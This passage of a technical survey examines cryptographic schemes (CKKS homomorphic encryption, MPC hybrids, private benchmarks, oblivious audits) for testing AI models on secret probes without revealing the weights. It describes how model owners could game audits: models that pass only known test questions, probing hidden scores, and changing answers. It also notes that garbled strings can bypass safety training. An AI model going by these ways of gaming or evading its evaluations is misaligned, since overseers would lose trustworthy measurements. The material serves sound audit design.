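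| Diagonal of the matrix | Rotated vector (encrypted) | Product, slot by slot |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 6, 11, 16 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 12, 33, 64 |
| 2, 7, 12, 13 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 4, 21, 48, 13 |
| 3, 8, 9, 14 | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 9, 32, 9, 28 |
| 4, 5, 10, 15 | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 16, 5, 20, 45 |
| Sum | | 30, 70, 110, 150 |

The owner can multiply a matrix by an encrypted vector by multiplying each diagonal of the matrix by a rotated copy of the vector and adding the results. This takes about as many rotations as the matrix has diagonals. The owner can avoid most of them by rotating the vector by a few small distances, adding up groups of products, and rotating each group's sum by a larger distance. For one feed-forward matrix of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Garimella and colleagues needed 272 rotations with this method, compared with 24,579 when they multiplied row by row.

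Rotations take a lot of computation because they also rearrange the secret key, so the rotated ciphertext no longer decrypts under the original key. The owner has to convert it back, a step called key switching, with an evaluation key that the inspector has prepared for that rotation distance. The distances the owner asks for could therefore hint at the size of its matrices. The owner can avoid this by requesting keys for a standard set of distances, such as all the powers of two, and combining those rotations.

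### Levels and bootstrapping

The weight in the worked example was a whole number. A weight of 2.5 would also need scaling, to 250. The product, 400 × 250 = 100,000, would then contain the factor of 100 twice and exceed the modulus. CKKS therefore begins with a much larger modulus, which Garimella and colleagues describe as about 1,500 bits long. After each multiplication, the owner divides the ciphertext by the scaling factor. This restores the scale of the message but shrinks the modulus by the same factor. Each division uses up one level, and when no levels remain, the owner cannot multiply further.

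A larger modulus would provide more levels, but with polynomials of the same length it would also make the key easier to find. Two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients of 1,500 bits each already take up about 25 megabytes, or 750 bytes for each number in the slots, compared with 2 bytes for an activation in ordinary use.

A language model needs far more multiplications in sequence than any safe modulus allows. Bootstrapping solves this problem, and *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) traces the technique to Craig Gentry's 2009 construction of the first FHE scheme. The owner runs the decryption procedure under encryption, which produces a refreshed ciphertext of the same message without revealing it.

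The worked example shows what this involves in CKKS. The inspector decrypted (1234, 4239) by computing 10,409 and then reducing it to 402. If the owner treated the same pair as a ciphertext with a larger modulus, the inspector would get 10,409, which is 402 plus an unwanted 10,007. The owner has to remove this multiple of 10,007 without seeing it, so it uses a sine wave that repeats every 10,007 and is almost a straight line near zero. When scaled suitably, the wave turns 10,409 into about 398, close to the correct 402. Real systems reduce the error by keeping the message much smaller relative to the modulus, and they approximate the sine with a polynomial.

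Evaluating that polynomial takes many multiplications, so bootstrapping uses up a large part of the levels it restores. Lim and colleagues report that bootstrapping often dominates the running time of an encrypted language model.

### Polynomials in place of curves

The owner can only add, multiply and rotate, so it must build softmax and the activation functions from polynomials. Lim and colleagues give a formula for the exponential: divide x by 128, add 1, and square the result seven times. For x = −1 this gives 0.3664, and the true value is 0.3679. For division, the owner can use Newton's method, which uses up levels with each repetition. To find 1/4, it starts with a guess such as 0.2 and repeatedly replaces its guess g with g × (2 − 4g), which gives 0.24, then 0.2496, then 0.249999.

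Park and colleagues compute softmax without very large exponentials. They shift the scores so that none is above zero, divide them by 4 and approximate their exponentials with a polynomial of degree 15. They then divide the resulting list by its Euclidean length, square every entry, and repeat both steps once. Squaring twice raises each exponential to the fourth power, which undoes the division by 4, and dividing by the length makes the final entries sum to one. The main part of this computation takes 8 levels, compared with 13 in the earlier method they built on.

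A polynomial approximates the intended curve only within a chosen range, and its values can become enormous outside that range. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) found that an ordinary-looking input can push a single activation outside its range and set off a cascade of overflows that makes the whole result unusable.

Language models make the problem worse because a few of their activations are very large. In Llama 2, Park and colleagues found inputs to the normalisation step as large as 2,244. Certain special tokens cause the largest values when they first appear in a text. Park and colleagues put these tokens at the start of every prompt and compute their effect in advance, which reduced the maximum to 7.65. They also rotate the model's internal vectors to spread a large value in one entry over many. They build this rotation into the weights, and the model's outputs stay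 the same. Together, these changes reduced the largest output of one feed-forward matrix from 311 to 1.9.

These ranges come from tests on sample text. An inspector's probes are more likely to produce values outside them, because the probes may be deliberately strange, such as garbled strings that can bypass a model's safety training. The owner could choose wider ranges, but these require higher-degree polynomials and more levels. The owner also cannot see when a computation has failed. The inspector would receive nonsense and might not know whether the model or the encryption had produced it.

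*SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) surveys 20 systems that run language models of up to 8 billion parameters under CKKS, a homomorphic encryption scheme. Only a fifth of the implementations run the standard model without retraining or substitutions and also encrypt the entire prompt. Park and colleagues do not alter the model's trained functions, but they encrypt only the last 128 tokens of a prompt of up to 4,096 tokens. An inspector could accept this if the unencrypted part were harmless background text.

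### The first and last steps

According to Lim and colleagues, existing systems assume that the client looks up each token's vector and then encrypts that vector. Garimella and colleagues point out that the lookup table consists of model weights. In the small version of GPT-2, the table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, nearly a third of the model's weights. The share is smaller in larger models, but an owner that wants to protect all its weights would have to do the lookup under encryption.

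Choosing the next token is also awkward. The inspector could decrypt the next-token scores, pick a token and send it back encrypted. This is simple but requires a round of messages for every token and shows the inspector all the scores. The owner can instead pick the token under encryption, and researchers have recently developed ways to do this with less computation. Lim and colleagues still regard fully private text generation as an open problem, because no single system combines the lookup, the choice of token and an encrypted store of the keys and values from earlier tokens.

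### Hybrids with MPC

A hybrid protocol uses homomorphic encryption for the matrix multiplications and MPC for everything else. Suppose the owner has computed (3702, 2710), which encrypts 12. Before returning it, the owner picks a random number, say 20, and subtracts it from the encrypted value. With the scaling factor of 100, the owner subtracts 2000 from the second number, which gives (3702, 710). The inspector decrypts this to −794, or about −8 after dividing by 100, and the owner keeps the 20. Because −8 and 20 add up to 12, they are secret shares of it. In a real protocol, the owner draws its random number from the whole range of the modulus.

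The parties then use MPC to apply the nonlinear function to the shares. The inspector encrypts its share of the result, the owner adds its own share to the ciphertext, and the next matrix multiplication begins. Because each multiplication starts with a fresh ciphertext, the owner needs no bootstrapping. MPC can also handle comparisons without a polynomial approximation that fails outside its range. However, the two sides have to exchange messages throughout the computation, as in other MPC protocols.

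The random 20 does not protect the weight, because it changed only the second number in the ciphertext and the first is still 3 × 1234. Hybrids therefore need circuit privacy at every step, and more urgently than a pure FHE system does, because the inspector sees the result of each matrix multiplication separately and could recover the matrix with ordinary linear algebra. *XONN* (2019) notes that Gazelle, an early hybrid for image recognition, proposed two ways to achieve circuit privacy but implemented neither. It estimates that noise flooding would have made the encrypted part of Gazelle 3 to 3.6 times slower.

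### Encrypting the weights as well

The owner doesn't need to encrypt its weights if the computation runs on its own machines. It would need to if the computation ran elsewhere, such as in a neutral data centre, or on the inspector's machines so that the inspector could be certain which program ran. The parties would then encrypt both the weights and the prompts under a joint key that neither can use alone.

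In the worked example, the owner and inspector could split the key of 5 into 2 for the owner and 3 for the inspector. To decrypt (3702, 2710), the owner computes 3702 × 2 = 7404 and the inspector computes 3702 × 3 = 11,106, which is 1099 modulo 10,007. The sum 7404 + 1099 + 2710 is 1206 modulo 10,007, as before.

Encrypting the weights takes much more computation, mainly because every weight is now a ciphertext. When the owner multiplied a ciphertext by 3, the result was another pair of numbers. The product of two ciphertexts has a third part, which depends on the square of the secret key, and whoever runs the computation has to remove it by key switching. *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference* (2022) measured this overhead and proposed leaving some of the weights unencrypted to reduce it. Rearranging a matrix also takes little computation when the weights are plain, but requires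 rotations when they are encrypted. Park and colleagues report that a standard method for multiplying two encrypted matrices takes three levels, while their own method, which needs one of the matrices in plain form, takes one.

The weights would also be far larger. At 750 bytes per number, 7 billion encrypted weights take up about 5 terabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format. Encryption with fewer levels would reduce the size, but the machine would then have to bootstrap sooner.

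Joint decryption can also reveal the owner's part of the key to the inspector. The inspector knows the 3702, so if the owner sends exactly 7404, the inspector can divide 7404 by 3702 to get that part. With both parts, it could decrypt the weights. The owner therefore has to add noise to the number it sends.

### What the owner can learn from a decrypted answer

A similar danger exists in the basic arrangement if the inspector shares what it has decrypted. Suppose the inspector tells the owner that (3702, 2710) decrypted to exactly 12.06. The owner then knows that 3702 × key + 2710 = 1206 modulo 10,007 and can solve for the key, which is 5. If the inspector says only "12", the owner's equation is off by the missing noise, and solving it gives the wrong key.

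*Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) reports that Li and Micciancio discovered this weakness of CKKS in 2021. They proposed adding random noise to a decrypted result before releasing it, and OpenFHE, a widely used software library, offers this protection. Later work found ways to defeat it when the parties choose the amount of noise for one computation and then run a different one. In an inspection, the owner controls the computation, so a dishonest owner could deliberately run a different one.

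Checri, Clet and colleagues (2026) proved in *Impossibility of CPAD security for a class of FHE schemes* that no scheme with a certain simple form of addition can be fully secure against an attacker who sees decrypted results. The basic versions of CKKS and most other practical FHE schemes add ciphertexts this way. Checri and colleagues also attacked a variant of CKKS that OpenFHE supports and recovered the entire secret key within hours on an average laptop.

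An inspector that announces only a total score, such as 73 correct answers out of 100, gives the owner very little information for working out the decryption key. The inspector takes a bigger risk if it publishes the decrypted scores as evidence when the owner disputes the verdict. If the owner can work out the key from those scores, it can read every stored prompt encrypted under that key. Using a new key for each batch of prompts would limit the damage.

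### The assumption behind the encryption

The secrecy of the prompts depends on how hard it is to solve a problem called ring learning with errors (ring-LWE). An attacker sees a random polynomial a and the polynomial a × s + e, where s is the secret key and e is small noise, and has to find s. This would be simple algebra without the noise, but because of it, the best practical attacks have to search for unusually short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with a great many dimensions. Designers usually aim for 128-bit security, which means the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

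Two attacks published in 2026 have lowered the security of existing systems. Many FHE designs use a sparse key, in which most coefficients are zero. This keeps the unwanted multiples of the modulus small during bootstrapping, so the sine polynomial has fewer waves to cover. *Careful with the Ring* (Hou and Jiang, 2026) presents a faster attack on sparse keys and applies it to 16 parameter sets from recent FHE papers. It improved on the best previous attack by up to 13 bits, a factor of about 8,000, and 12 of the 16 sets fell below 128 bits of security. *An Improved Hybrid Dual Attack on LWE with Sparse Secrets* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that one version of BGV, another FHE scheme, was up to 18 bits weaker than its designers had stated.

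An attack that takes 2¹¹⁰ steps is still far beyond any computer. But an inspector whose prompts must stay secret for decades would want to restore the full security margin. It could use a key with more non-zero coefficients, which makes bootstrapping take more computation, or a smaller modulus, which requires bootstrapping more often. Park and colleagues' Llama 2 system also uses a sparse key, so its parameters need checking against the new attacks.

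A result Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 raises a longer-term doubt. An internal research version of its Claude model found a quantum algorithm for ring-LWE and related problems whose running time grows much more slowly with the length of the polynomials than that of earlier attacks. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that ring-LWE can no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm is impractical for now. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, estimated that breaking even the weakest versions of the current encryption standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers.

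The standards use polynomials with 256 to 1,024 coefficients, which Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, describes as much too short for the attack to matter. CKKS typically uses 65,536 coefficients, and the attack's advantage grows with this number, so Ryan's assessment may not carry over to CKKS. CIRG gives no estimate for FHE. Aaronson expects cryptographers to fall back on lattice problems without the ring structure, which require larger keys. This would be harder for CKKS because it uses the ring to pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext.

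A separate attack on ring-LWE needs no quantum computer, but it also has no practical effect. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, derives the attack from an algorithm that OpenAI announced in October 2026. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

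For rival states, how long the encryption will hold matters more than how hard it is to break today. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that officials already worry about adversaries collecting encrypted data now and decrypting it a decade later. A model's owner could likewise store every encrypted prompt from an inspection and wait for a better attack. In the basic arrangement, the owner does not run the same risk because it keeps its weights to itself. But under a joint key, the other side could store the encrypted weights as well.

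## Which schemes have been proposed or built for inspecting models this way?

Most encrypted language-model systems let a customer get an answer from a model without showing the question to the company that runs it, which cryptographers call private inference. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026), for example, the customer encrypts the prompt, but the system treats the weights and architecture as public and assumes that the server follows the protocol.

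An inspection has to hide the weights too, and it needs three things that a customer can do without:

- **Hidden scoring.** A customer decrypts the answer and reads it. An owner may not want an inspector to collect thousands of answers from a version without safeguards, so the protocol has to compare the answers with the answer key before anyone decrypts anything. The answer key and the scoring rule then become secret inputs, like the prompts.
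- **An agreed output.** The parties have to settle in advance what the computation reveals, such as a total score or a pass or fail, and who receives it.
- **Proof of which model was run.** A customer who gets poor answers can go elsewhere. An inspector needs evidence that the owner used the weights it deploys.

Few proposals for auditing advanced AI attempt all of this. Bucknall and colleagues reviewed the main ones in 2025 and found that most protect the owner and let it see the whole audit. One proposal from 2023 requires the owner to read and approve all the inspector's code. ZkAudit and a similar scheme use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a result is correct without revealing the weights, but they too assume that the owner sees every question. Other proposals give inspectors deeper access to the model on the owner's own servers, where the owner can watch them. A few researchers have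 worked on hiding both the test and the model since 2018, so Bucknall and colleagues' conclusion that cryptographic work on audits had so far protected only the model is slightly too strong. Most of these researchers had loans, medical images or discrimination in mind, and their models were small.

### Testing a product before buying it

Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell (2018), in *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation*, consider a buyer who wants to test a seller's model. The title refers to the economist George Akerlof's argument that if buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones ("lemons"), the bad ones drive the good ones off the market. Buchsbaum and colleagues prove that for any finite test the seller knows, there is a model that answers every test question correctly and every other question wrongly. The seller only has to store the right answers. Writing a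 new test for every model is expensive, but the buyer can reuse a test that is kept secret.

In this design, the buyer holds the test, the seller holds the model, and an MPC protocol computes the score. This also protects the seller, because a buyer who cannot see the model cannot tailor a test to make it fail and push down the price.

A seller could work out the secret questions by submitting many slightly different models and comparing their scores. To prevent this, the protocol adds random noise to each score and announces only "pass" or "fail". Buchsbaum and colleagues prove that the buyer can then use n secret questions to judge a number of models that grows almost as fast as n². But their formula requires about six million questions for the buyer to pass every model at least ten percentage points above the threshold and fail every model at least ten points below it, with a one-in-ten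 chance of any mistake. A much smaller test might work well in practice, but the theorem would not cover it.

Buchsbaum and colleagues tested their design on a small model and left out the noisy pass-or-fail step, so they measured private inference and not a full inspection. In their experiment, a lender held a model of 32 small decision trees that predicted the return on a loan, and a customer held 48 facts about their finances. Three servers ran the model in 15.4 seconds, and each exchanged about 125 megabytes with the others. The protocol could withstand one malicious server but not two.

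Xu, van der Maaten and Hannun (2022), in *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing*, a paper first released in 2020, reverse the roles. Here the model's owner is the buyer and wants to know whether someone else's dataset would improve its model. Training the model on the new data inside MPC would answer the question, but it takes a long time, and neither party can see whether the training is going well. Xu and colleagues instead estimate how much the model's error would fall with the formula

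gₜᵀ H⁻¹ gₐ.

Here gₜ shows how the error on the owner's test data changes with each weight, gₐ shows the same for the new dataset, and H describes how sharply the training error curves around the current weights. The owner can compute gₜᵀ H⁻¹ in ordinary software without the other party. Only gₐ and the final multiplication require MPC, because they depend on both parties' secrets.

The two parties learn a single number, or a single bit if the model's owner has set a threshold beforehand. The estimates ranked datasets of handwritten digit images with varying amounts of wrong labels almost correctly, with a correlation of 0.96. The private part of the computation took about as long as one pass of training. But Xu and colleagues tested only logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network, and assumed semi-honest parties. An inspection could likewise have each side do as much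 as it can on its own unencrypted data before the private computation begins.

Soin, Bhatu and colleagues (2021) ran a complete test on a neural network in *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing*. One machine represented a vendor with a 7-million-parameter model that diagnoses chest X-rays, and the other represented a hospital with 1,149 images from seven sites in the United States and India. The test used no dealer or other third party. Each image took 15 minutes and 60 gigabytes of communication, compared with 0.3 seconds in ordinary software. Processing all the images one at a time would take 12 days and transfer 69 terabytes, although many machines could share the work. The model's accuracy was practically the same as without encryption.

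Soin and colleagues argue that 15 minutes per image is short compared with the weeks or months that lawyers need to negotiate access to patient data. The same argument should apply to states, which may never agree on access. But the protocol revealed the model's prediction for every image and left the scoring to the hospital. A model owner that wanted to reveal only a total score would need a protocol that also does the scoring.

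### Fairness audits

A regulator that tests a company's model for discrimination needs data on people's race, gender or health, but sharing that data is often not allowed. In *Blind Justice* (2018), users send their ordinary data to the regulator and encrypted versions of their sensitive data to both the regulator and the company. The two then use MPC to compute whether the model is fair while keeping the model secret. The regulator still sees the ordinary data unencrypted.

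*Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2020) adds a certificate. The regulator queries the secret model through MPC as often as it needs. If the model passes, the regulator signs a hash of it, a short fingerprint that would change if the company changed any weight. When a customer later uses the model through private inference, the protocol checks that the company is using the certified weights. Segal and colleagues assume that the company may be malicious but the regulator and customers are semi-honest. The assumption about the regulator may not hold between rival states, where the inspector may be as keen to steal the weights as the owner is to cheat.

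Segal and colleagues also consider a company that already knows the test data. In that case, the regulator makes random changes to the examples before using them. This helps only if the changes affect fair and unfair models differently.

*PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) is a software library that hides the scoring as well. The company splits its weights into secret shares, and an investigator does the same with its test data, including the correct answers and each person's group. Two or three servers then compute the model on the shares. With two servers, the company and the investigator can each run one. With three, both parties hand the computation to outside servers, at most one of which may be corrupt.

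For each person, the servers compute one hidden bit that is 1 if the model predicted "yes" and another that is 1 if the correct answer is "yes". A third hidden bit is 1 if the person belongs to the protected group. The product of the three is 1 only for a correct "yes" about a member of that group. The servers add up such products and divide to get shares of the model's success rate for each group. They send these shares to the investigator, who alone learns the rates. The servers do not learn how many people are in each group.

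| Model and test | Servers | Time if semi-honest | Time if malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, 47 parameters, 200 people | Three | 1.4 seconds | 6.4 seconds |
| | Two | 3.3 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Emotion recognition, 1.48 million parameters, 56 images | Three | 30 seconds | 3.3 minutes |
| | Two | 1.6 hours | 11.9 hours |

Auditing the image model took over 1,400 times as long with two servers and malicious security as with three semi-honest servers. Rival states would need the slower arrangement. Pentyala and colleagues reply that an audit, unlike a live service, can usually run slowly.

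The servers spent less than four minutes of the 11.9 hours on hidden scoring and the rest on running the model. But they only had to compare labels, such as "happy" and "sad". Multiple-choice questions for a language model would be equally simple to score, whereas a human expert or a second language model would have to grade a long answer about weapons design. The expert would have to read the answer, and the second model would also have to run under MPC to keep the answer hidden.

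Owners can also use such methods to check their own models. The US government's *Privacy-Preserving Model Auditing* demonstrates Private Join and Compute, a protocol that calculates how well a model performs for each group when another party holds the personal data.

### Hiding only the answers

A published test on bioterrorism or cyberwarfare would serve as a manual if it included the correct answers. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) therefore proposes publishing the questions in plain text but only hashes of the correct answers. Anyone can compute the hash of a given answer, but the only way to recover an answer from its hash is to guess. The owner runs its model privately, hashes the model's answers and checks whether they match the published hashes, the same way websites check passwords.

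Several experts write the questions, answer each other's questions, and hash their answers. The organiser keeps only the questions on which enough hashes agree, so it can check the quality of the test without seeing any correct answers.

This method protects the weights completely, because the model never leaves the owner's machines, and the test runs at normal speed on a model of any size. It protects the answers less well. Bricman suggests a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute per guess on one processor core. If the answer is one of 100,000 known chemical names, one core could try them all in 69 days, but 1,000 cores would need less than two hours. A language model could shorten the search by putting the most likely names first. For a yes-or-no question, two guesses would be enough to find the answer.

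The answers also have to be short and exact, because changing a single character changes the whole hash. This rules out questions that ask for a plan or an explanation. The questions are public, so they reveal which dangers worry the experts, and an owner can train its model on them. The owner also marks its own test and can lie about the result, so a rival state could not rely on it. Bricman accepts that the method is useful only to parties that sincerely want to know what their own models can do.

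Bricman also considers revealing only the total number of correct answers. The owner could still change one answer and see whether the total falls, which would show that the old answer was right. The same attack would work against an MPC protocol that gave the owner exact scores for unlimited attempts. Two defences are the noisy pass-or-fail rule from *Turning Lemons into Peaches* and a limit on the number of attempts.

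*DEP* (2026) takes a simpler approach. It keeps the answer key and scoring software on the test-maker's server, where the tested model's answers are sent for grading. This leaves no hashes to guess at and allows long answers, but it still does not hide the questions.

### Private benchmarks for language models

Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, built an open-source platform for testing language models on secret benchmarks. It offers five arrangements, which differ in whom the parties have to trust:

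- The test-maker sends its questions to the model's owner and trusts the owner not to train on them.
- The test-maker runs an openly available model itself, and others trust it to report the results correctly.
- Both parties send their secrets to a trusted third party.
- Both send their secrets to a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor, and trust the hardware.
- The two parties run the model together under MPC.

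For MPC, the platform uses Sigma, the two-party system based on function secret sharing. Rajore and colleagues gave each party a machine with one Nvidia H100 processor and connected the machines at 24 gigabits per second. They measured the time on ten samples of 100 tokens each and calculated the communication for the whole test.

| Model and task | Questions | Time per question, ordinary | Time per question, MPC | Data exchanged for the whole test |
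|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, judging the sentiment of a sentence | 1,821 | 0.0014 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 1.4 terabytes |
| Airavata (a Hindi model), judging whether one sentence follows from another | 5,010 | 0.0083 seconds | 12.2 seconds | 76 terabytes |
| Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, predicting the last word of a passage | 5,153 | 0.053 seconds | 12.3 seconds | 199 terabytes |

At these speeds, the Llama 2 test would take about 18 hours, roughly 230 times as long as in ordinary software. Rajore and colleagues call this tractable, and it is for two companies with machines in the same data centre. Two states would probably keep their machines in different countries, and sending 199 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 18 days.

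These figures come from favourable conditions. The answer in all three tasks is a label or a word, so the model needs only about one pass per question, far fewer than for a long answer. The parties must also be semi-honest and know the model's architecture.

Rajore and colleagues say the parties need not trust anyone under the MPC option, but Sigma relies on a dealer. The dealer would have to prepare 255 gigabytes of keys per pass, or about 1.3 million gigabytes for the Llama 2 test. The communication figures do not seem to include these keys.

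TRUCE partly answers the objection that nobody can check the quality of a secret test. The test-maker publishes a commitment to each question, a value that fixes the question without revealing it. An outside auditor then picks 100 questions at random, and the test-maker has to reveal them to the auditor, while the model's owner sees none. If 5% of the questions were bad, the chance that all 100 would turn out good is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But a dishonest test-maker could show the auditor one test and use another. To rule this out, the test-maker would have to give a zero-knowledge proof that the questions used in the MPC match the published commitments. Rajore and colleagues describe this step but report no measurements of it.

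### What has changed since 2024

No scheme published in 2025 or 2026 appears to run a language model larger than TRUCE's 7 billion parameters while MPC or FHE hides both the test and the weights. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) still uses TRUCE as its example of private benchmarking. Trask and colleagues used a secure enclave to test a Gemini model on secret prompts.

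Other recent designs keep the language model out of the encrypted computation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) rejects both MPC and FHE for the near term and calls FHE impractical by several orders of magnitude for such models. It suggests running the model in an enclave and perhaps using cryptography for small tasks such as adding up scores. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) applies homomorphic encryption only to a small scoring function that checks the behaviour of AI agents. A server compares an encrypted query with encrypted reference data, and a trusted controller decrypts the result. Fully protecting each party's data from the other remains a possible extension.

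In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) hide which questions count instead of the questions themselves. They cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches, and deleted what the regulators would have found.

In their scheme, the two sides agree on a large set of candidate questions. The owner runs its model on all of them without encryption and commits to the table of answers. The inspector secretly picks a random subset and fetches those answers by private information retrieval, a method for reading one entry in a database without revealing which one. As in the private lookup of a token's vector, the inspector sends an encrypted list of zeros with a single one, and the owner multiplies its table by that list. A retrieval takes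 only one such multiplication, while running a neural network under homomorphic encryption takes at least one per layer. Retrieving an entry from a one-gigabyte table takes about 0.12 seconds and less than a megabyte of communication.

Suppose a company's model favours one group by one percentage point more than the rules allow. If the company knows which 400 people are in the test, half from each group, it can pass by changing two answers. If the 400 are hidden among 2,000, by the paper's formula it must change about 220 answers for a 95% chance of passing. The inspector can catch such changes if it already knows the model's true answers for a few people, perhaps from the public version of the service. With five such people, each with an 80% chance of going unnoticed by the company, the inspector's chance of catching it rises from about 2% when the company knows the 400 to 37% when they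 are hidden.

A company willing to risk failing could do better than this comparison suggests. If it changed only 10 of the 2,000 answers, the overall difference would fall to the limit and the company would pass about half the time. The inspector would have only about a 2% chance of catching it.

The inspector can also read answers it did not select unless the owner adds further protection, although Godinot and colleagues state that it learns only the answers it selects. Multiplying a table by a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere returns a whole column, so the inspector sees every answer in that column.

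Godinot and colleagues tested the scheme only on small classifiers for credit, reoffending and hate speech. But the method could suit a very large language model, because the owner runs its model in the ordinary way. Hiding 5,000 questions among 50,000 would take only ten times as much computation as an ordinary test. The owner would still see all 50,000 questions and could train on them afterwards, so an inspector could not use the method for questions that draw on classified knowledge.

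## How much slower is encrypted inference on the models tested so far?

Whether MPC or FHE is faster depends on the network as well as the model, because MPC spends much of its time sending messages, while FHE spends nearly all of its time computing. Huang and colleagues compared the two on the same type of machine, with one Nvidia A6000 graphics processor. They tested the FHE scheme CKKS and two kinds of MPC, one that converts shares to binary to compare hidden numbers and one that uses function secret sharing (FSS).

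The table gives their times in seconds for one 128-token input to BERT-Base, which has 110 million parameters. A message and its reply take 0.02 milliseconds on the local networks and 70 milliseconds on the long-distance ones.

| Network | FSS, online phase | FSS, both phases | Binary conversion, online phase | Binary conversion, both phases | FHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, 1 GB per second | 2.3 | 24 | 8.2 | 9.1 | 149 |
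| Local, 50 GB per second | 1.3 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 149 |
| Long-distance, 70 MB per second | 47 | 301 | 232 | 243 | 149 |
| Long-distance, 1 GB per second | 34 | 55 | 186 | 187 | 149 |
| Long-distance, 50 GB per second | 33 | 38 | 182 | 183 | 149 |

Binary conversion needs about 2,500 round trips, which take 175 seconds at 70 milliseconds each, and more bandwidth does not shorten that time. Function secret sharing (FSS) needs only about 450 round trips, which take 32 seconds, but its 16.8 gigabytes of keys take four minutes to send at 70 megabytes per second, or 17 seconds at one gigabyte per second. The network hardly affects the speed of fully homomorphic encryption (FHE). FHE was by far the slowest method on a local network, but on the slowest long-distance connection, only FSS with its keys already delivered was faster.

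Some of these times are estimates. Huang and colleagues ran both MPC parties on one machine and calculated the network time from the number and size of the messages. Under FHE, one of BERT-Base's matrix multiplications did not fit in the processor's memory, so they timed a smaller one and scaled up the result. Before softmax, the FHE version subtracts a constant instead of finding and subtracting the largest score.

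FHE compares better with MPC on small models. BERT-Tiny, with 4.4 million parameters, took 4.0 seconds under FHE, less than under either kind of MPC on any long-distance network. From BERT-Tiny to BERT-Base, the FHE time grew 37-fold because the arithmetic grew about 55-fold. Over long distances, the MPC times grew only about sixfold, in line with the increase from 2 layers to 12, because each layer adds a fixed number of round trips.

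### Many probes at once

An inspector usually has hundreds of probes ready at once, and MPC can process them in the same round trips. On the long-distance line of one gigabyte per second, batching 128 inputs cut the time for binary conversion from 187 seconds per input to about 7, counting both phases. FSS took about 24 seconds per input instead of 55, or about 2 seconds if the keys were already in place. Batching did not speed up FHE, because a single input already filled the processor's memory.

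Batching saves waiting time but doesn't reduce the data sent per input. At 70 megabytes per second, binary conversion still took about a minute per input and FSS about five minutes, mostly to deliver keys. Two states could avoid that delay by preparing the keys in advance and carrying them to the site on disks, but the disks would have to be fast. Huang and colleagues calculated that reading keys at one gigabyte per second would cut the number of inputs processed per second to 12% of the online rate.

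The FHE times in this comparison are already out of date. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a compiler that plans an encrypted computation and divides it among several processors. With this compiler, a single Nvidia A100 ran BERT-Base in 24.6 seconds. The same algorithm had taken 602 seconds on an A100 with its designers' own software. A single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, took 17.8 seconds with the compiler.

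FHE is therefore probably now faster than either kind of MPC for a single input over a long-distance connection. A faster processor would hardly speed up MPC there, because the parties spend most of the time waiting for each other. MPC is still faster for large batches over a fast connection.

### Memory, energy and money

Under FHE, the largest layer of BERT-Base would need an estimated 112 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than twice what an A6000 has. Moving the excess to the computer's main memory could make that layer's matrix multiplication 30 times slower. FSS used about 19 gigabytes of main memory, mostly for keys, and binary conversion used less than one gigabyte. Both needed at most 4 gigabytes of graphics memory.

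Huang and colleagues estimate that FHE uses the most energy in nearly every setting and binary conversion the least. In the smaller models, though, processors waiting for messages used up to half of the energy for binary conversion.

The financial cost of MPC depends mainly on how much data the parties send. Huang and colleagues assumed cloud prices of about $0.02 per gigabyte transferred and $0.001 per second of computing. At those prices, sending the FSS keys for one BERT-Base input costs about 34 cents, while 149 seconds of FHE costs about 15 cents. Binary conversion sends less data, so it often costs less than FSS and sometimes less than FHE.

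### FHE with 7 to 8 billion parameters

Researchers have since run FHE on models about 70 times larger than BERT-Base. In January 2026, Park and colleagues published times for Llama 2 and quoted earlier results from three other systems, NEXUS, MOAI and Cerium. They gave much shorter times in slides from March 2026. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* describes Themis, a system that runs on a single processor. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) presents AR-HE, which also chooses each output token under encryption.

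| System | Model | Processors | Encrypted tokens | Prefill | Each output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEXUS | Llama 3 8B | 4 A100 | 8 | 52 seconds per token on average | – |
| MOAI | Llama 3 8B | 1 A100 | 8 | 225 seconds | – |
| Cerium | Llama 3 8B | 8 H100 | 128 | 295 seconds | – |
| Cerium | Llama 3 8B | 8 B200 | 128 | 134 seconds | – |
| Park and colleagues, January | Llama 2 7B | 8 RTX 4090 | last 128 of 4,096 | 85 seconds | 33 seconds |
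| Park and colleagues, March | Llama 2 7B | 8 RTX 5090 | 128 | 15 seconds | 1 second |
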